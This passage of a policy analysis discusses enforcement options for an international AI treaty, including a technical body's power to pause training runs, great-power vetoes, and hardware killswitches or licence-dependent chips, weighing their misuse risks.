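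Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can pause an approved run that shows worrying capabilities, and states must switch off hardware that the body can't verify. But each Council member can veto the body's decisions, so the United States or China could use its veto to try to keep its own chips running. The specimen clause keeps chips off until the technical body has accounted for a gap in monitoring. This rule would be safer if it applied automatically.

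Hardware could enforce such a rule. Scher and colleagues suggest deterring withdrawal with "mutual killswitches", which would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or with chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. A temporary version would let an accuser stop a training run within minutes without an airstrike, but a hostile government could also use it to shut down a rival's hospitals and banks if they depended on the same chips. The parties could reduce this danger by limiting each shutdown to one site and a few days, and requiring a panel's approval to extend it.
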